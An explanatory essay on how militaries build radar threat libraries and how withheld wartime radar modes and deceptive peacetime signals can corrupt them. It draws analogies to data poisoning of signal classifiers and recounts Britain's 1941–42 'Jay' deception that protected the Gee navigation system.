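# Secret wartime radar modes and misleading peacetime signals as a precedent for poisoning training data

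## How threat libraries are built from an enemy's signals

Armed forces identify enemy radars largely by comparing their signals with a threat library, a stored set of descriptions of known emitters (transmitting devices, here usually radars). A receiver on an aircraft or ship measures a transmission and searches the library for the same measurements. Analysts compile the descriptions from electronic intelligence (ELINT), which is drawn from intercepted signals that carry no messages. Much of the interception happens in peacetime, and the opponent controls what is transmitted. A radar crew that knows somebody is listening can keep one operating mode off the air until war starts, or can transmit signals to mislead the listener. By controlling what a rival's collectors hear, an opponent may also influence what the rival's machines learn. This matters more now that air forces want to use data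 from the same libraries to train machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new signals.

### From a pulse to a match

A typical radar sends out a short burst of radio energy, waits for an echo, and repeats. Three measurements describe much of this pattern. They are the burst's frequency, its duration (the pulse length), and the time from the start of one burst to the start of the next (the pulse repetition interval). Chain Home, the British radar network that began work in 1938, is a convenient example because its hardware fixed its settings. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, describes it as sending 25 pulses a second, each 20 microseconds long, at 20 to 30 megahertz. Its pulse repetition interval was therefore 40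 milliseconds.

These numbers are clues to a radar's purpose, because physics limits which values suit each task. An echo from a target at distance R returns after a time 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. If the echo arrives after the next pulse has left, the radar cannot determine which pulse produced it. A simple radar can therefore measure distance unambiguously only up to c × (repetition interval) / 2, which is 150 kilometres for an interval of one millisecond. Radars that search at long range tend to use long intervals. A radar that guides a missile towards a nearby aircraft can use much shorter ones, so a short interval is one hint, among others, that the radar is being used to aim a weapon.

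Suppose the library entry for a hypothetical "Radar A" gives a band of values for each measurement: a frequency of 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz, a repetition interval of 1,000 to 1,200 microseconds, and a pulse length of 1 to 2 microseconds. If a receiver measures 3.0 gigahertz, 1,100 microseconds and 1.5 microseconds, all three values fall inside the bands, and the cockpit display shows Radar A. If the interval were 600 microseconds instead, the receiver would find no match, or it would display the wrong name if another radar's entry covered that value. Wider bands allow for more variation in Radar A's signal but overlap more with the bands of similar radars.

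Vedula and colleagues call this kind of identification a "memory game". Operators first did it by hand, looking signals up in printed tables. Later receivers encoded each pulse automatically, and the tables became computer files. Early radar warning receivers recorded a handful of measurements per signal, while a modern one may record hundreds, partly because radar designers have used increasingly elaborate digital coding since the 1970s. The extra measurements allow finer comparisons, but a receiver that works this way can still identify only signals that somebody has already recorded and described.

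For decades, threat libraries remained workable because a radar's circuits largely fixed its signal. On some older sets, the crew had to swap circuit boards to change it. A software-defined radar generates its signal in code and can alter it from one pulse to the next. This makes the radar harder to identify from a library. It presumably also makes deception cheaper, since an opponent no longer needs separate parts for its peacetime and wartime signals. The hardware still adds small unintended distortions that very sensitive collectors can sometimes detect. Vedula and colleagues expect the vast majority of emitters to remain conventional for years to come.

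### One signal's route to the aircraft

Suppose Radar A, on a coast, starts transmitting while an American RC-135, a large jet equipped to collect signals, flies offshore. Vedula and colleagues divide what follows into eight steps: collection, processing, analysis, archiving, a second round of analysis focused on the emitter itself, software development, testing, and use.

Collection depends most on the opponent, because the right sensor has to be in the right place while the radar is on. Specialists told the RAND team in interviews that collecting a single signal can take anywhere from a day to years. Software on board the aircraft then converts the recording into a standard format and compares it with known signals. If a known radar is transmitting as it always has, the software finds a match and the system updates the existing record with little human involvement. An unfamiliar signal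 goes to analysts, who test it for one type of modulation after another and may have to request another collection flight.

Once analysts have described a signal, describing the emitter takes much longer, since one radar may use many different signals and a pilot needs to know which missile goes with the radar. Analysts combine the intercepts with reconnaissance imagery and records of the opponent's deployed forces, and they model what the radar can do. The results go into a central US database named after the process it serves, Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming. The National Air and Space Intelligence Center, the Air Force's centre for technical intelligence on foreign weapons, maintains the database.

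The database has drawn on more than intercepts. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an instruction that has since been replaced, required the centre's predecessor to merge its own analysis with ELINT from the National Security Agency and data from other technical intelligence centres. The predecessor also had to predict, on request, the total capabilities of enemy systems, including modes held back for war, and report those predictions through the same database. An entry could therefore describe something that no collector had recorded. The instruction also provided for work on foreign equipment that the United States had acquired, and anyone with a radar in a laboratory can measure modes that its owner never transmits in public. Both provisions limit how much an opponent gains by controlling its transmissions.

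Programmers next turn the database entries into a mission data file, the version of the threat library that goes onto a particular aircraft. The file often includes preset responses to each threat. Receivers differ in how many and what kind of measurements they take, so programmers must translate the same entry separately for each type of receiver. Testers then simulate the emitter and check the new file against it, and ground crews load the file. The whole sequence takes weeks at best and often many months.

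Testing probably would not expose a deception. Vedula and colleagues describe it as a check that the receiver responds properly to the emitter as intelligence has modelled it. If the model and the mission data file both rest on the same misleading recordings, they will match and the file will pass. The automation earlier in the chain has a related weakness, because a strange signal gets an analyst's attention but one that closely imitates a familiar emitter can pass through most of the chain without it. Both weaknesses follow from the process the RAND team describes, but the team was concerned with speed and did not report them as findings.

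### How few aircraft do the collecting

Vedula and colleagues count 17 RC-135V/W Rivet Joint aircraft and two RC-135U Combat Sent, and there were still only two Combat Sent aircraft in January 2026. Rivet Joint crews detect, identify and locate signals across the spectrum and pass the results on in near real time, according to *RC-135V/W Rivet Joint* (2025), a fact sheet from Air Combat Command, the Air Force command that operates the aircraft. Combat Sent crews take precise measurements of individual radars. According to Air Combat Command's *RC-135U Combat Sent* (2026), a typical Combat Sent crew has 20 or more people, and their data go into national databases.

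The Rivet Joint fleet has grown a little. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RC-135V/W Rivet Joint* now lists eight V models and 12 W models. An earlier version listed eight and nine, which add up to RAND's figure of 17. Including the two RC-135U Combat Sents, the total is now 22 aircraft instead of 19. The magazine's *USAF & USSF Almanac 2026* (2026) lists 26 RC-135s of all variants at the end of September 2025, with an average age of about 62 years.

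Britain also flies three Rivet Joints, and the United States gathers signals with Army aircraft, some drones and satellites as well. Fighters carry warning receivers that record signals they cannot identify, but Vedula and colleagues found no requirement to feed those recordings automatically into a common database. The specialised aircraft do not spend all their time collecting for threat libraries, because more urgent tasks often displace slow technical collection. The RAND team concludes that the bottleneck is more severe than people commonly suppose.

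Vedula and colleagues treat the scarcity as a problem of supply. It should also make the data easier for an opponent to shape, though this is an inference from their figures, not a claim they make. An RC-135 is a jet about 41 metres long that shows up on the opponent's radar, so the opponent often knows when one is in range. Suppose a crew must practise a secret mode for ten hours a year, and a collector is within range 5 per cent of the time. If the crew practises at random hours, it can expect to expose the mode for half an hour a year, which may be enough for a good recording. If it waits for the aircraft to leave, it exposes nothing to it. Waiting fails against a collector the crew does not know about, such as a hidden ground receiver, and becomes impractical when there are so many collectors that one is always in range.

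When recordings are scarce, each one also carries more weight. If an entry rests on four intercepts and the opponent staged three of them, the entry describes the staged signals. Three staged intercepts among four hundred would look odd, and an analyst might well look into the cause. But more recordings help only if they come from different places and occasions. If the same few aircraft made all four hundred on the same predictable route, the opponent could have staged every one.

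Vedula and colleagues point out that the specialised aircraft are few and cannot safely fly close to threats during a conflict, so data on how opponents use their systems in wartime is scarce. Even without deception, a threat library therefore relies heavily on peacetime behaviour, and war does not automatically correct its errors.

### Wartime reserve modes

The standard term for what an opponent holds back is a wartime reserve mode (WARM), though some writers say "war reserve mode". The US military's definition covers characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures that will add to military effectiveness if they are "unknown to or misunderstood by" opposing commanders before use, but that those commanders could exploit or neutralise if they knew of them in advance. Examples include a frequency that a radar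 never uses in peacetime and an unpractised procedure for one radar to hand a target over to another.

The quoted phrase covers two different conditions. Secrecy is enough to keep a mode unknown to the opponent, provided nobody transmits it where the opponent can detect it. For a mode to be misunderstood, the opponent must have observed something and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Somebody may have encouraged that mistake, but the definition does not require deception.

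The term usually refers to a secret way of operating a radar or other military system that its owner keeps unused, or nearly so, until war. A transmission or radar signature that the owner shows in peacetime so that a watching opponent records something unrepresentative of wartime is better called a misleading peacetime signal. An armed force can use either method alone or combine them, hiding the real mode and showing the opponent a substitute.

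### Missing, false and unrepresentative entries

A threat library can fail in ways that need different remedies. Radar A, the example used earlier, has a normal repetition interval of 1,100 microseconds.

| Fault in the library | What the library holds | What happens in war |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | Nothing about a 600-microsecond mode | Radar A switches to 600 microseconds |
| False entry | An 800-microsecond mode under Radar A's name, recorded from a decoy transmitter beside it | Radar A never uses 800 microseconds |
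| True but unrepresentative entry | The 1,100-microsecond mode, correctly recorded many times | Radar A can still use 1,100 microseconds but seldom does |

A missing entry may at least be noticed, because when a receiver finds no match, or only a partial one, someone can record the failure and send it for analysis. The first days of a war may therefore supply data that peacetime collection could not. The gap is less likely to be noticed if the new signal falls within another radar's bands.

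A false entry is harder to notice than a missing one, because the receiver still reports an identification whenever a signal fits it, and the user has little reason to doubt the result. Collecting more signals fixes a missing entry, but it can reinforce a false one if collectors keep returning to the same site where the opponent stages its signals. A better remedy is evidence the opponent did not prepare, such as a captured radar or a recording made from a direction the opponent was not guarding.

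An entry that is true but unrepresentative is the hardest to find, because it passes every accuracy check. Radar A did transmit at 1,100 microseconds on all those days. The mistake is to treat the record of those days as a forecast. Deleting the entry would be wrong, since Radar A may use the mode again, but the library lacks any indication of how far to rely on it.

One decision by an opponent can cause more than one of these faults. If Radar A's owner reserves the 600-microsecond mode for war, the library lacks an entry for that mode, and its entry for the 1,100-microsecond mode is unrepresentative of the radar as a whole. Entries can also be unrepresentative without any deceit, because peacetime crews follow training timetables and safety rules and are not under fire.

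### What carries over to machine learning

Air forces hope to use machine learning to identify unfamiliar signals in flight and work out how to counter them, without waiting for a new mission data file. This approach is usually called cognitive electronic warfare. Vedula and colleagues recommend moving toward it, but they warn that such systems "must still be trained on data from such libraries". Faults in the library can therefore pass into the classifier, where they are harder to inspect than in a table of values.

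Vedula and colleagues also want the planned systems to look beyond the shape of the pulses and consider when and where a radar transmits and how its crew behaves. They mention a crew that gives itself away by testing its set at the same time every day. An opponent can fake habits as well as pulses, and it takes little effort to run a daily test at noon for years and drop it on the first day of war.

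Three terms from machine learning describe the ways in which a classifier can then go wrong.

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting a model's training data so that the model learns something false. In the radar case, the opponent switches on the decoy beside Radar A whenever an RC-135 approaches. Analysts label the recordings "Radar A", and a classifier trained on them learns to associate an 800-microsecond interval with that radar. In war, the opponent can place decoys wherever it wants Radar A to appear to be. The opponent controls the signal but not the labels, so the scheme works only if the analysts attribute the decoy's signal to Radar A.

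Evasion means deceiving a trained model through its input, without changing its training. In this case, the recordings are reliable and the classifier has learned Radar A correctly. On the night of an attack, the radar's crew reshapes its pulses to resemble commercial communications traffic, and the classifier labels the signal harmless. Vedula and colleagues note that radars that use or mimic digital modulation can already be hard to tell from commercial systems.

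Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a classifier may be trained on thousands of peacetime recordings of Radar A with pulses 1,100 microseconds apart. In wartime, the pulses may be 600 microseconds apart because the radar's crews now expect targets at close range. This shift can happen without an enemy plan, since fear, haste and battle damage could also change the signals.

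On these definitions, withholding a mode is a distribution shift that the opponent has arranged in advance. Every recording in the training set is accurate, and the harm comes from what is missing. A decoy's signal recorded under a real radar's name is plainly poisoning. The noon test falls between the two. Its recordings are accurate, but it counts as poisoning if the crew kept up the habit to make a watching system learn a false pattern, and as ordinary distribution shift if they simply preferred to test the set at that hour. The recordings would be identical either way, so an analyst needs evidence of the opponent's intentions from outside the signals to tell the two apart.

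## American doctrine on withheld modes and deceptive signals

Written policy can supply some of the evidence about intentions that intercepted signals lack. The United States is the best-documented case because its joint doctrine, the guidance that all its armed services share, openly covers both wartime reserve modes and deceptive signals. The doctrine classifies reserve modes as electromagnetic protection, along with radars that vary their pulse rate and radios that change frequency, and deceptive signals as electromagnetic attack, along with jamming.

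### Who controls a reserve mode

Joint doctrine defines reserve modes as those that forces deliberately hold back for war or an emergency and that are "seldom, if ever, applied or intercepted" before then. The word "seldom" allows for some peacetime use. The definition does not specify who may designate a mode as reserved or who may order its first use.

The answers are presumably in two older papers, parts of which the 1994 US Air Force instruction on reprogramming put into effect. One is *Wartime Reserve Modes*, a policy memorandum that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued on 13 July 1990. The other is a plan for implementing such modes, dated 10 October 1987. The titles and dates show that the United States had a standing policy by the last years of the Cold War, but not its terms.

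Doctrine gives more detail on who controls jamming. A commander with "electromagnetic attack control authority" may order forces to start or stop transmitting. The joint force commander should delegate this authority to the lowest level where someone understands the surrounding signals, controls the equipment and can monitor the effect. Joint force commanders must also have procedures for safeguarding, using and transferring the waveforms (the exact forms of transmitted signals) of reprogrammable equipment. This requirement seems to cover a reserve mode stored in a software-defined radar.

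A radar's secret reserve mode probably needs tighter control than a jammer. A jamming order mostly affects one battle, but the first use of a reserve mode can compromise it wherever the opponent might later face the same radar. That is a reason to let only senior commanders decide when to use the mode, though this is an inference from how the modes work.

The limits on tests and exercises are only partly public. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare (EW)* (2021), an instruction that binds the Air Force and Space Force, requires units that test or train with electronic warfare equipment in the United States and Canada to follow a manual from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The manual is restricted. Its subject is electronic attack, so it may not cover a radar's reserve mode.

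Engineers can test a secret signal without broadcasting it by using a shielded chamber with a lining that absorbs radio energy. The Air Force runs a large one, the Benefield Anechoic Facility, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A whole aircraft can stand inside with its transmitters on while engineers record the signals. A Department of the Air Force instruction describes such chambers as a "highly secure and controlled environment". They would be well suited to testing a reserve mode, although the instruction's description does not mention one.

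### Three kinds of electromagnetic deception

Joint doctrine defines electromagnetic deception as the deliberate use of electromagnetic energy to mislead an enemy or the enemy's weapons. Methods include transmitting, altering, reflecting and suppressing energy, so silence counts as deception if the aim is to mislead. Doctrine divides electromagnetic deception into manipulative, simulative and imitative types. The radar examples below illustrate how each could work.

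Manipulative deception changes the telltale features of a force's own transmissions, by removing revealing ones or adding misleading ones. For example, a missile battery's radar might use a short pulse repetition interval to guide missiles in war, while its crew transmits in peacetime only at a long interval typical of a search radar. Foreign collectors would then record a real signal from the radar, and their analysts might conclude that it only searches. This is the most direct way to corrupt a peacetime library, because analysts will file the signal under the radar that sent it. The owner does not need a decoy that analysts would have to mislabel as that radar.

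The same category also covers withholding. If the crew uses its usual search mode for real searches and never transmits the short interval, it leaves a gap in the library without adding a false feature. Doctrine does not need to separate withholding from false signals, since either may mislead a commander, but they leave different data in the library.

Simulative deception imitates a real or invented capability. A crew might park a van in an empty field and transmit an exact copy of a known radar's pulses. The library's description of that radar would stay correct, but the opponent's record of where such radars are would be wrong. Armed forces keep that record as part of an electromagnetic order of battle, a list of the other side's transmitters with their locations and roles. If the van instead transmitted pulses that no real radar uses, analysts might add a nonexistent radar to the library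 as well as to the order of battle.

Imitative deception copies the enemy's own emissions. For example, a device can pick up an enemy radar's pulse and send back copies after a short delay, so that the operator sees nonexistent ships or aircraft. Solomon (2013), an analyst and former US Navy surface warfare officer, records in *Maritime Deception and Concealment* that the Allies used false-target generators during the Second World War to suggest that a large naval force was present. Solomon adds that modern equipment can store an enemy waveform digitally, modify it slightly and return it with precise timing. The categories overlap here because the signal imitates the enemy's radar and the resulting picture simulates a fleet.

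Imitative deception mostly works in battle and does not change a peacetime library. The victim already knows how its own radar transmits, so a false echo gives it no reason to revise that description. The older radio version worked the same way. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), which reprints an Air Force pamphlet, describes British stations that received the signals of German navigation beacons and retransmitted them from five to ten miles away. German bomber crews took false bearings, and some became so lost that they landed at British bases. The deception succeeded because the crews acted on the signals that night, and it did not depend on anyone storing them.

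A false entry, by contrast, can spread beyond the library. The Department of the Air Force wants signals from reconnaissance missions to go into the simulated environments where crews train. If an opponent staged those signals, American crews could spend years practising against a radar that behaves differently in war. The instruction tasks Air Combat Command with validating the threat databases in training devices, but staged signals could pass that check as easily as the test of a mission data file.

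Doctrine also separates electronic attack from military deception, which aims to lead an opposing commander to a particular decision. The two need different legal authorities. Solomon explains that military deception uses the enemy's surveillance network as a channel for a false story, and its target is the leader who will act on that story. A plan to mislead foreign radar analysts for years would not fit neatly into either category. The false signal would enter through a sensor, as in electronic attack, but its effect would come long afterwards and might depend more on a software engineer than on a commander.

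### Silence and decoys against Soviet ocean surveillance

The best evidence of American practice is naval. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union tried to track US warships with a network that included satellites, aircraft and listening stations. The US Navy responded with emission control, restricting its forces' radio and radar transmissions. According to Solomon, the Navy repeatedly showed that this could severely limit, or even eliminate, the usefulness of Soviet sensors that relied on detecting ships' transmissions.

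Under emission control, some ships could still transmit. If the force needed a radar search, a ship or aircraft could carry it out from a position that did not reveal where the others were. Ships could communicate over narrow beams or through relays that were hard to intercept. But the force had much less communications capacity than usual, so unit commanders needed rehearsed responses and the freedom to act on their own initiative. A fleet could also plan its route around the known orbits of reconnaissance satellites.

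Solomon reports that the Navy periodically used decoy groups to draw Soviet reconnaissance and strike forces away from a main force under emission control. A decoy ship can do this by imitating the communications of a ship that has gone quiet. Equipment from after 1945 could also enlarge a small vessel's radar echo and imitate a larger ship's radio signals and underwater sounds at the same time. Such combinations matter because an observer can compare readings from different kinds of sensor. Solomon argues that deception usually works best when it addresses all of the observer's sensors at once.

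These operations took place in peacetime against a real opponent, which makes them the closest American practice to a misleading peacetime signal. But their purpose was to mislead the observer about which ship was where, and the deception had to last only while the main force was moving. A decoy group also relies on the opponent having an accurate library of signals. If Soviet analysts had held a false description of an American carrier's signals, a decoy that reproduced the true signals would not have looked like a carrier. In machine learning terms, these decoys resemble evasion more than poisoning.

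Emission control could also leave Soviet collectors with fewer and less representative recordings as a side effect, but Solomon writes about tracking and does not measure this. He judges success over a long rivalry without giving rates or durations, so his account is stronger evidence that the practice existed than of how well it worked.

Some transmitters use waveforms that are very difficult to detect or analyse, but Solomon warns that an opponent may eventually extract even these from the background. He therefore recommends keeping certain critical capabilities as a war reserve and using them "only when absolutely necessary", even in combat. Each use gives the opponent another chance to record the signal.

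Most of the public American record on shaping an opponent's radar data concerns withholding. It includes a formal definition of reserve modes, the titles and dates of high-level policy papers, and Solomon's description of both the Navy's silence and the case for a war reserve. The record on deliberately false peacetime radar signals is much thinner. Doctrine has categories broad enough to include such signals, but that is not evidence that anyone sent them. The Navy used decoys for a related purpose. Neither the doctrinal definitions nor Solomon's account of the decoy groups includes a case of an American crew transmitting false pulse measurements so that a foreign library would store them. Any such operation would presumably be secret, so the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that none took place.

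### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

A secret radar mode is hard to practise because rehearsing it in the open means transmitting it where a listener could record it. Emission control also needs frequent practice, but crews can rehearse silence as often as they like because it gives a listener little to record. Simulators can teach operators which controls to use and what the display should look like. They are less useful for learning how the real signal behaves in rain, over rough ground or beside other radars, because programmers must already know those effects to simulate them.

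A secret mode also receives less testing. Suppose engineers run it 20 times in a shielded chamber and see no fault. A mode that fails 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 20 runs (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A mode that fails 1 per cent of the time would have about the same chance of passing 300 runs. A mode in everyday use can reach 300 runs in ordinary service, but a secret one may never do so.

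Even this calculation is too favourable to the secret mode, because it assumes that test conditions resemble war. The Department of the Air Force acknowledges that a test chamber reproduces open air only within limits, which depend on the frequency, the size of the chamber and the system under test. Chambers can create denser mixtures of signals than outdoor ranges can, but a radar designed to follow an aircraft 100 kilometres away cannot do so across a room. Engineers have to feed it an artificial echo, so the accuracy of the test depends on how well they model that echo. Joint doctrine warns more generally that reliability and safety problems become more likely when equipment operates in a signal environment it was not designed or tested for.

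Friendly forces may also fail to recognise the mode. An allied pilot's warning receiver works from a library too, and it may report a friendly radar's reserve mode as unknown or as an enemy missile radar. The pilot could then take evasive action or attack the friendly radar. Joint doctrine allows for this kind of problem by providing for electronic warfare equipment to be reprogrammed in response to changes by friendly forces as well as enemies.

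Putting the reserve mode in every friendly mission data file before war starts would help friendly forces recognize it, but any copy of the file could leak the secret, whether through a crashed aircraft or somebody with access. The Air Force also maintains a separate reprogramming database for countries that buy American equipment, so that coalition forces can work together to some degree until commanders in the region can supply updates. Including the reserve mode in that database would share the secret with foreign governments, but if it is left out, their aircraft may misidentify an American radar on the first day of fighting. How the United States resolves this dilemma is not public, and the dilemma itself is an inference from how the libraries work.

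Keeping reserve frequencies secret also complicates frequency planning. Commanders maintain restricted frequency lists, partly to keep their own jammers from disrupting friendly equipment, but a jamming unit cannot avoid a reserve frequency it does not know about. In peacetime, American forces abroad also need the host country's permission to transmit, and a detailed request could disclose the frequency they want to protect.

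### Secrecy and deterrence

A capability cannot deter an opponent who does not know it exists. The political scientists Green and Long (2020) examine the resulting trade-off in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political influence, but it gives the opponent a chance to develop a countermeasure. If the state keeps the secret, they write in the abstract, adversaries will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". They had raised the problem earlier in the essay *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), which opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union builds an automatic device to deter a nuclear attack but has not yet announced it when the attack comes.

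Green and Long qualify the view, held by most earlier scholars, that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. They argue that in long peacetime rivalries, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if it is uncertain whether the opponent could counter it. Duplication presumably matters because a state with another way to do the same job loses less if the opponent defeats the capability it revealed.

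For radar modes, the argument mostly favours secrecy. An opponent that records a new mode can usually begin to respond by adding it to a library, so there is less doubt that it can counter the mode than there would be with, say, a new type of submarine. An owner with several reserve modes might be able to reveal one to impress an opponent, but an owner with only one would give up most of its advantage by doing so.

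Allison and Herzog (2020) replied to Green and Long's article in the same journal. Their reply, *Correspondence*, raised the risks of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. This is a possible drawback of revealing a radar mode, because an opponent that can study the signal might copy the technique for its own radars as well as learn to detect it. The drawback would be small for a simple change of pulse interval, which any competent radar designer could already make, and larger for an unfamiliar form of signal processing.

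A government can also reveal part of a capability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how states choose what to show and conceal, with American aircraft such as the B-1 and B-2 bombers among its cases. A government can show that an aircraft exists while hiding how well it performs. The equivalent for a radar would be to announce that it has secret modes without transmitting any of them. Published American doctrine already does this in a general way by defining reserve modes. An opponent therefore has reason to expect surprises but cannot tell how much they would change the outcome of a battle, so the deterrent effect is probably weak.

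The best time to reveal a mode may be during a crisis. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* uses formal models and historical cases to identify three reasons states might disclose secret capabilities in a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Late disclosure suits radar because the American process for turning an intercept into a new mission data file takes weeks at best. An owner who first transmits the mode a few days before fighting begins may therefore lose little of its military value. But the opponent then has only those few days to understand the signal. If its receivers report only that the signal is unfamiliar, its government has no clear reason to back down and might take the signal as a sign that an attack is coming.

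## Britain hides the Gee navigation system, 1941–42

The public American record contains no case of a crew sending false signals so that a foreign library would store them, but Britain did something close to this in 1941. The Royal Air Force (RAF) was about to equip its bombers with Gee, a new radio navigation system, and the Germans might already have had a trial set. Reginald Victor Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence for the Air Staff, made up a different system called "Jay" and arranged for real radio beams to make it credible. These were wartime signals, but Gee had not yet guided a full-scale raid, so German listeners, like peacetime collectors, had to describe a system before its owner used it in earnest.

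### How Gee fixed a position

A Gee master station in Britain sent out a short radio pulse. Secondary stations, which the original design placed about 130 kilometres away, sent their own pulses when they received it. A navigator in the aircraft saw all the pulses on a cathode-ray tube and measured the delays between them.

Each delay gave the difference between the aircraft's distances from two stations. Radio waves travel 0.3 kilometres in a microsecond, so a secondary station 130 kilometres from the master would reply 433 microseconds after the master transmitted. An aircraft equally far from both stations would receive the two pulses 433 microseconds apart. If the navigator measured 533 microseconds instead, the extra 100 microseconds meant that the secondary station was 30 kilometres farther away than the master. All the points with that difference lie on a curve called a hyperbola, and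 the RAF printed such curves on its charts. Another secondary station supplied a second curve, and the aircraft was where the two crossed.

Gee could locate an aircraft to within a few hundred metres at ranges of up to about 350 miles. The aircraft only received signals, so any number of crews could use the system at once without revealing themselves.

Gee was vulnerable to jamming because its signals were faint over Germany. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. For a bomber 300 miles from a Gee station and 15 miles from a German jammer of equal power, the jamming would be 400 times stronger than the Gee signal. The Germans could therefore jam Gee without a large transmitter, but only if they knew which signals to jam.

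A jammer can fail if its designer has one detail wrong, as the historian Alfred Price shows in a paper in the RAF Museum's *Electronic Warfare*, a collection from a 2002 seminar. In November 1940, the RAF deployed a jammer called Bromide against X-Gerät, a system of radio beams that guided German bombers. On the night of the raid on Coventry, Bromide was probably on the correct frequency, but its signal carried a tone of 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000. Filters in the German receivers separated the two tones, so the jamming did not disturb the bombers. British intelligence officers discovered the mistake when they examined a captured receiver. An enemy's mistake about how a system works can therefore protect the system even after the enemy has heard its signals, but the protection may end when the enemy obtains the equipment.

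### The lost Wellington and the invention of Jay

On the night of 11 August 1941, two aircraft bombed by Gee alone with remarkable accuracy. The following night, a Wellington bomber carrying a Gee set with no self-destruct charge failed to return from a raid on Hanover. The RAF suspended the trials immediately, but on 18 August it ordered Gee into production. The first large Gee raids were still months away, so the Germans might have time to study the wreck.

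Jones (1978) devotes a chapter of *Most Secret War*, his memoir of wartime intelligence, to his efforts to hide Gee. First, the British stopped using the word "Gee" in their communications and sent false messages about a system called "Jay". Jones hoped that the similar names would cause confusion. For example, a German interrogator who had already heard a prisoner mention Gee might decide that the man had said Jay.

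Jones also disguised the signals. Engineers added aerials to the Gee stations to transmit extra pulses that were not synchronised with the real ones. These hid the fixed delays between stations, on which a Gee position depends. A listener who timed a false pulse against a real one would have found that the gap kept changing, so the timing would not have suggested a navigation system. Gee also began in the same band as the Chain Home radars, so the unrelated pulses could easily have passed for more British coastal radar.

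The invented system needed its own signal, so the British transmitted false Knickebein beams over Germany. In Knickebein, the simplest German bombing aid, a station sent Morse dots in one narrow beam and dashes in another that partly overlapped it. A pilot in the overlap heard a steady note and could follow it towards the target until a second beam crossed the first, marking where to drop his bombs. According to Price's RAF Museum paper, German bombers could pick up Knickebein with the receiver they already carried for landing in bad weather. The same receiver could presumably pick up a British imitation. Under current American doctrine, the extra pulses would count as manipulative deception and the false beams as simulative deception.

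The last part of the scheme was a report planted through a German spy who was secretly working for the British. He told the Germans that he had overheard RAF men talking carelessly in a hotel, and that one of them had dismissed Jay as a mere copy of Knickebein. Jones thought the compliment would please the Germans and make them more willing to trust the report.

### Five months without serious jamming

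The RAF first used Gee on a large raid on the night of 8 March 1942, when about 200 aircraft attacked Essen. Crews first met serious jamming on the night of 4 August, also on the way to Essen. The interference grew as they approached the city, and Gee was unusable 10 to 20 miles from the target.

| Night | Event | Days since the loss near Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 1941 | A Wellington with a Gee set fails to return | 0 |
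| 8 March 1942 | First large Gee raid, on Essen | 208 |
| 30 May 1942 | Thousand-bomber raid on Cologne | 291 |
| 8 June 1942 | Three months after the first large raid | 300 |
| 4 August 1942 | First serious jamming | 357 |

Jones had expected that, even with the deception, the Germans would need only three months to begin jamming Gee. They took almost five. The difference is the error in his forecast, and it does not measure how much time the deception gained. Nobody knows how long Gee would have lasted without Jay.

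The British response to Knickebein shows roughly how fast a determined defender could work. An RAF aircraft first picked up the beams in June 1940, Winston Churchill gave jamming the highest priority, and the new jamming unit was ready two months later. If the Germans also needed two months to build and place their jammers, they must have understood Gee by about early June 1942. On that assumption, for three months after the first large raid they either had not understood it or had not decided to act.

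German organisation could explain much of those three months. *The Crucible of War*, an official history published by the Government of Canada, describes a German radio listening service that monitored bomber crews' tests of their electronic equipment before a raid. From these, it could often predict by mid-afternoon which squadrons would fly that night and by what route. But the service had no direct command link to the headquarters that ran the German night fighters, and the informal arrangements for passing on information sometimes broke down. In May 1942, Hitler and his circle still considered the night air war minor compared with the fighting in the Soviet Union, and they refused to give radar development a higher priority. Senior Luftwaffe officers mostly had little technical background, and the German electronics industry struggled to produce enough vacuum tubes. The history gives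 these as reasons for delays in defending against bombers generally, not in jamming Gee, but a jamming programme would have needed the same industry and commanders.

The RAF also protected Gee by withholding it. For almost seven months after the loss near Hanover, it flew no large Gee raids over Germany. The Germans had little reason to investigate a navigation system that was not yet guiding bombs to their cities, and they had few chances to capture another set. Withholding Gee would have protected it for a time even without false beams.

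Once the raids began, neither method could hide the equipment for long. The British lost 41 of the 1,047 aircraft they sent to Cologne on 30 May, or 3.9 per cent. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in 100 sorties is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.961^100). Crashes and fires would have destroyed many of the sets, but the Germans needed only one in fair condition. Jay probably helped most, if it helped at all, before March 1942. A German engineer who understood the Hanover set in autumn 1941 could have had jammers ready for the first raid, but the Germans had none in place by then.

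The best evidence that Jay worked is therefore that the Germans did not jam Gee on the first raid, but this is circumstantial. The Hanover set may have burned or sat unexamined in a store. Jones is also the main witness to the success of his own scheme. His honesty is not in doubt, but British intelligence officers had misjudged their own countermeasures before. They concluded that their Bromide jamming had succeeded once corrected, because the German pathfinder unit that used X-Gerät never again led a raid as destructive as the one on Coventry. Years later, Price interviewed about six of the unit's radio operators, and none could remember hearing the jamming. In the unit's raid reports, he found only four cases of effective jamming. He attributed the poorer results to cloud, moonless nights and less combustible targets.

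The months without jamming were valuable, whatever their cause. On the night of 13 March, crews using Gee lit up Cologne with flares and incendiaries for the aircraft behind them, and Bomber Command judged the attack five times as effective as its previous one on the city. Wellingtons with Gee also flew in the first wave of the thousand-bomber raid, and about three-fifths of the bombing photographs from that raid showed points within three miles of the aiming point. The raid fell within the three months that Jones had expected to pass without jamming, so Gee would probably still have been usable that night even if his forecast had been exactly right.

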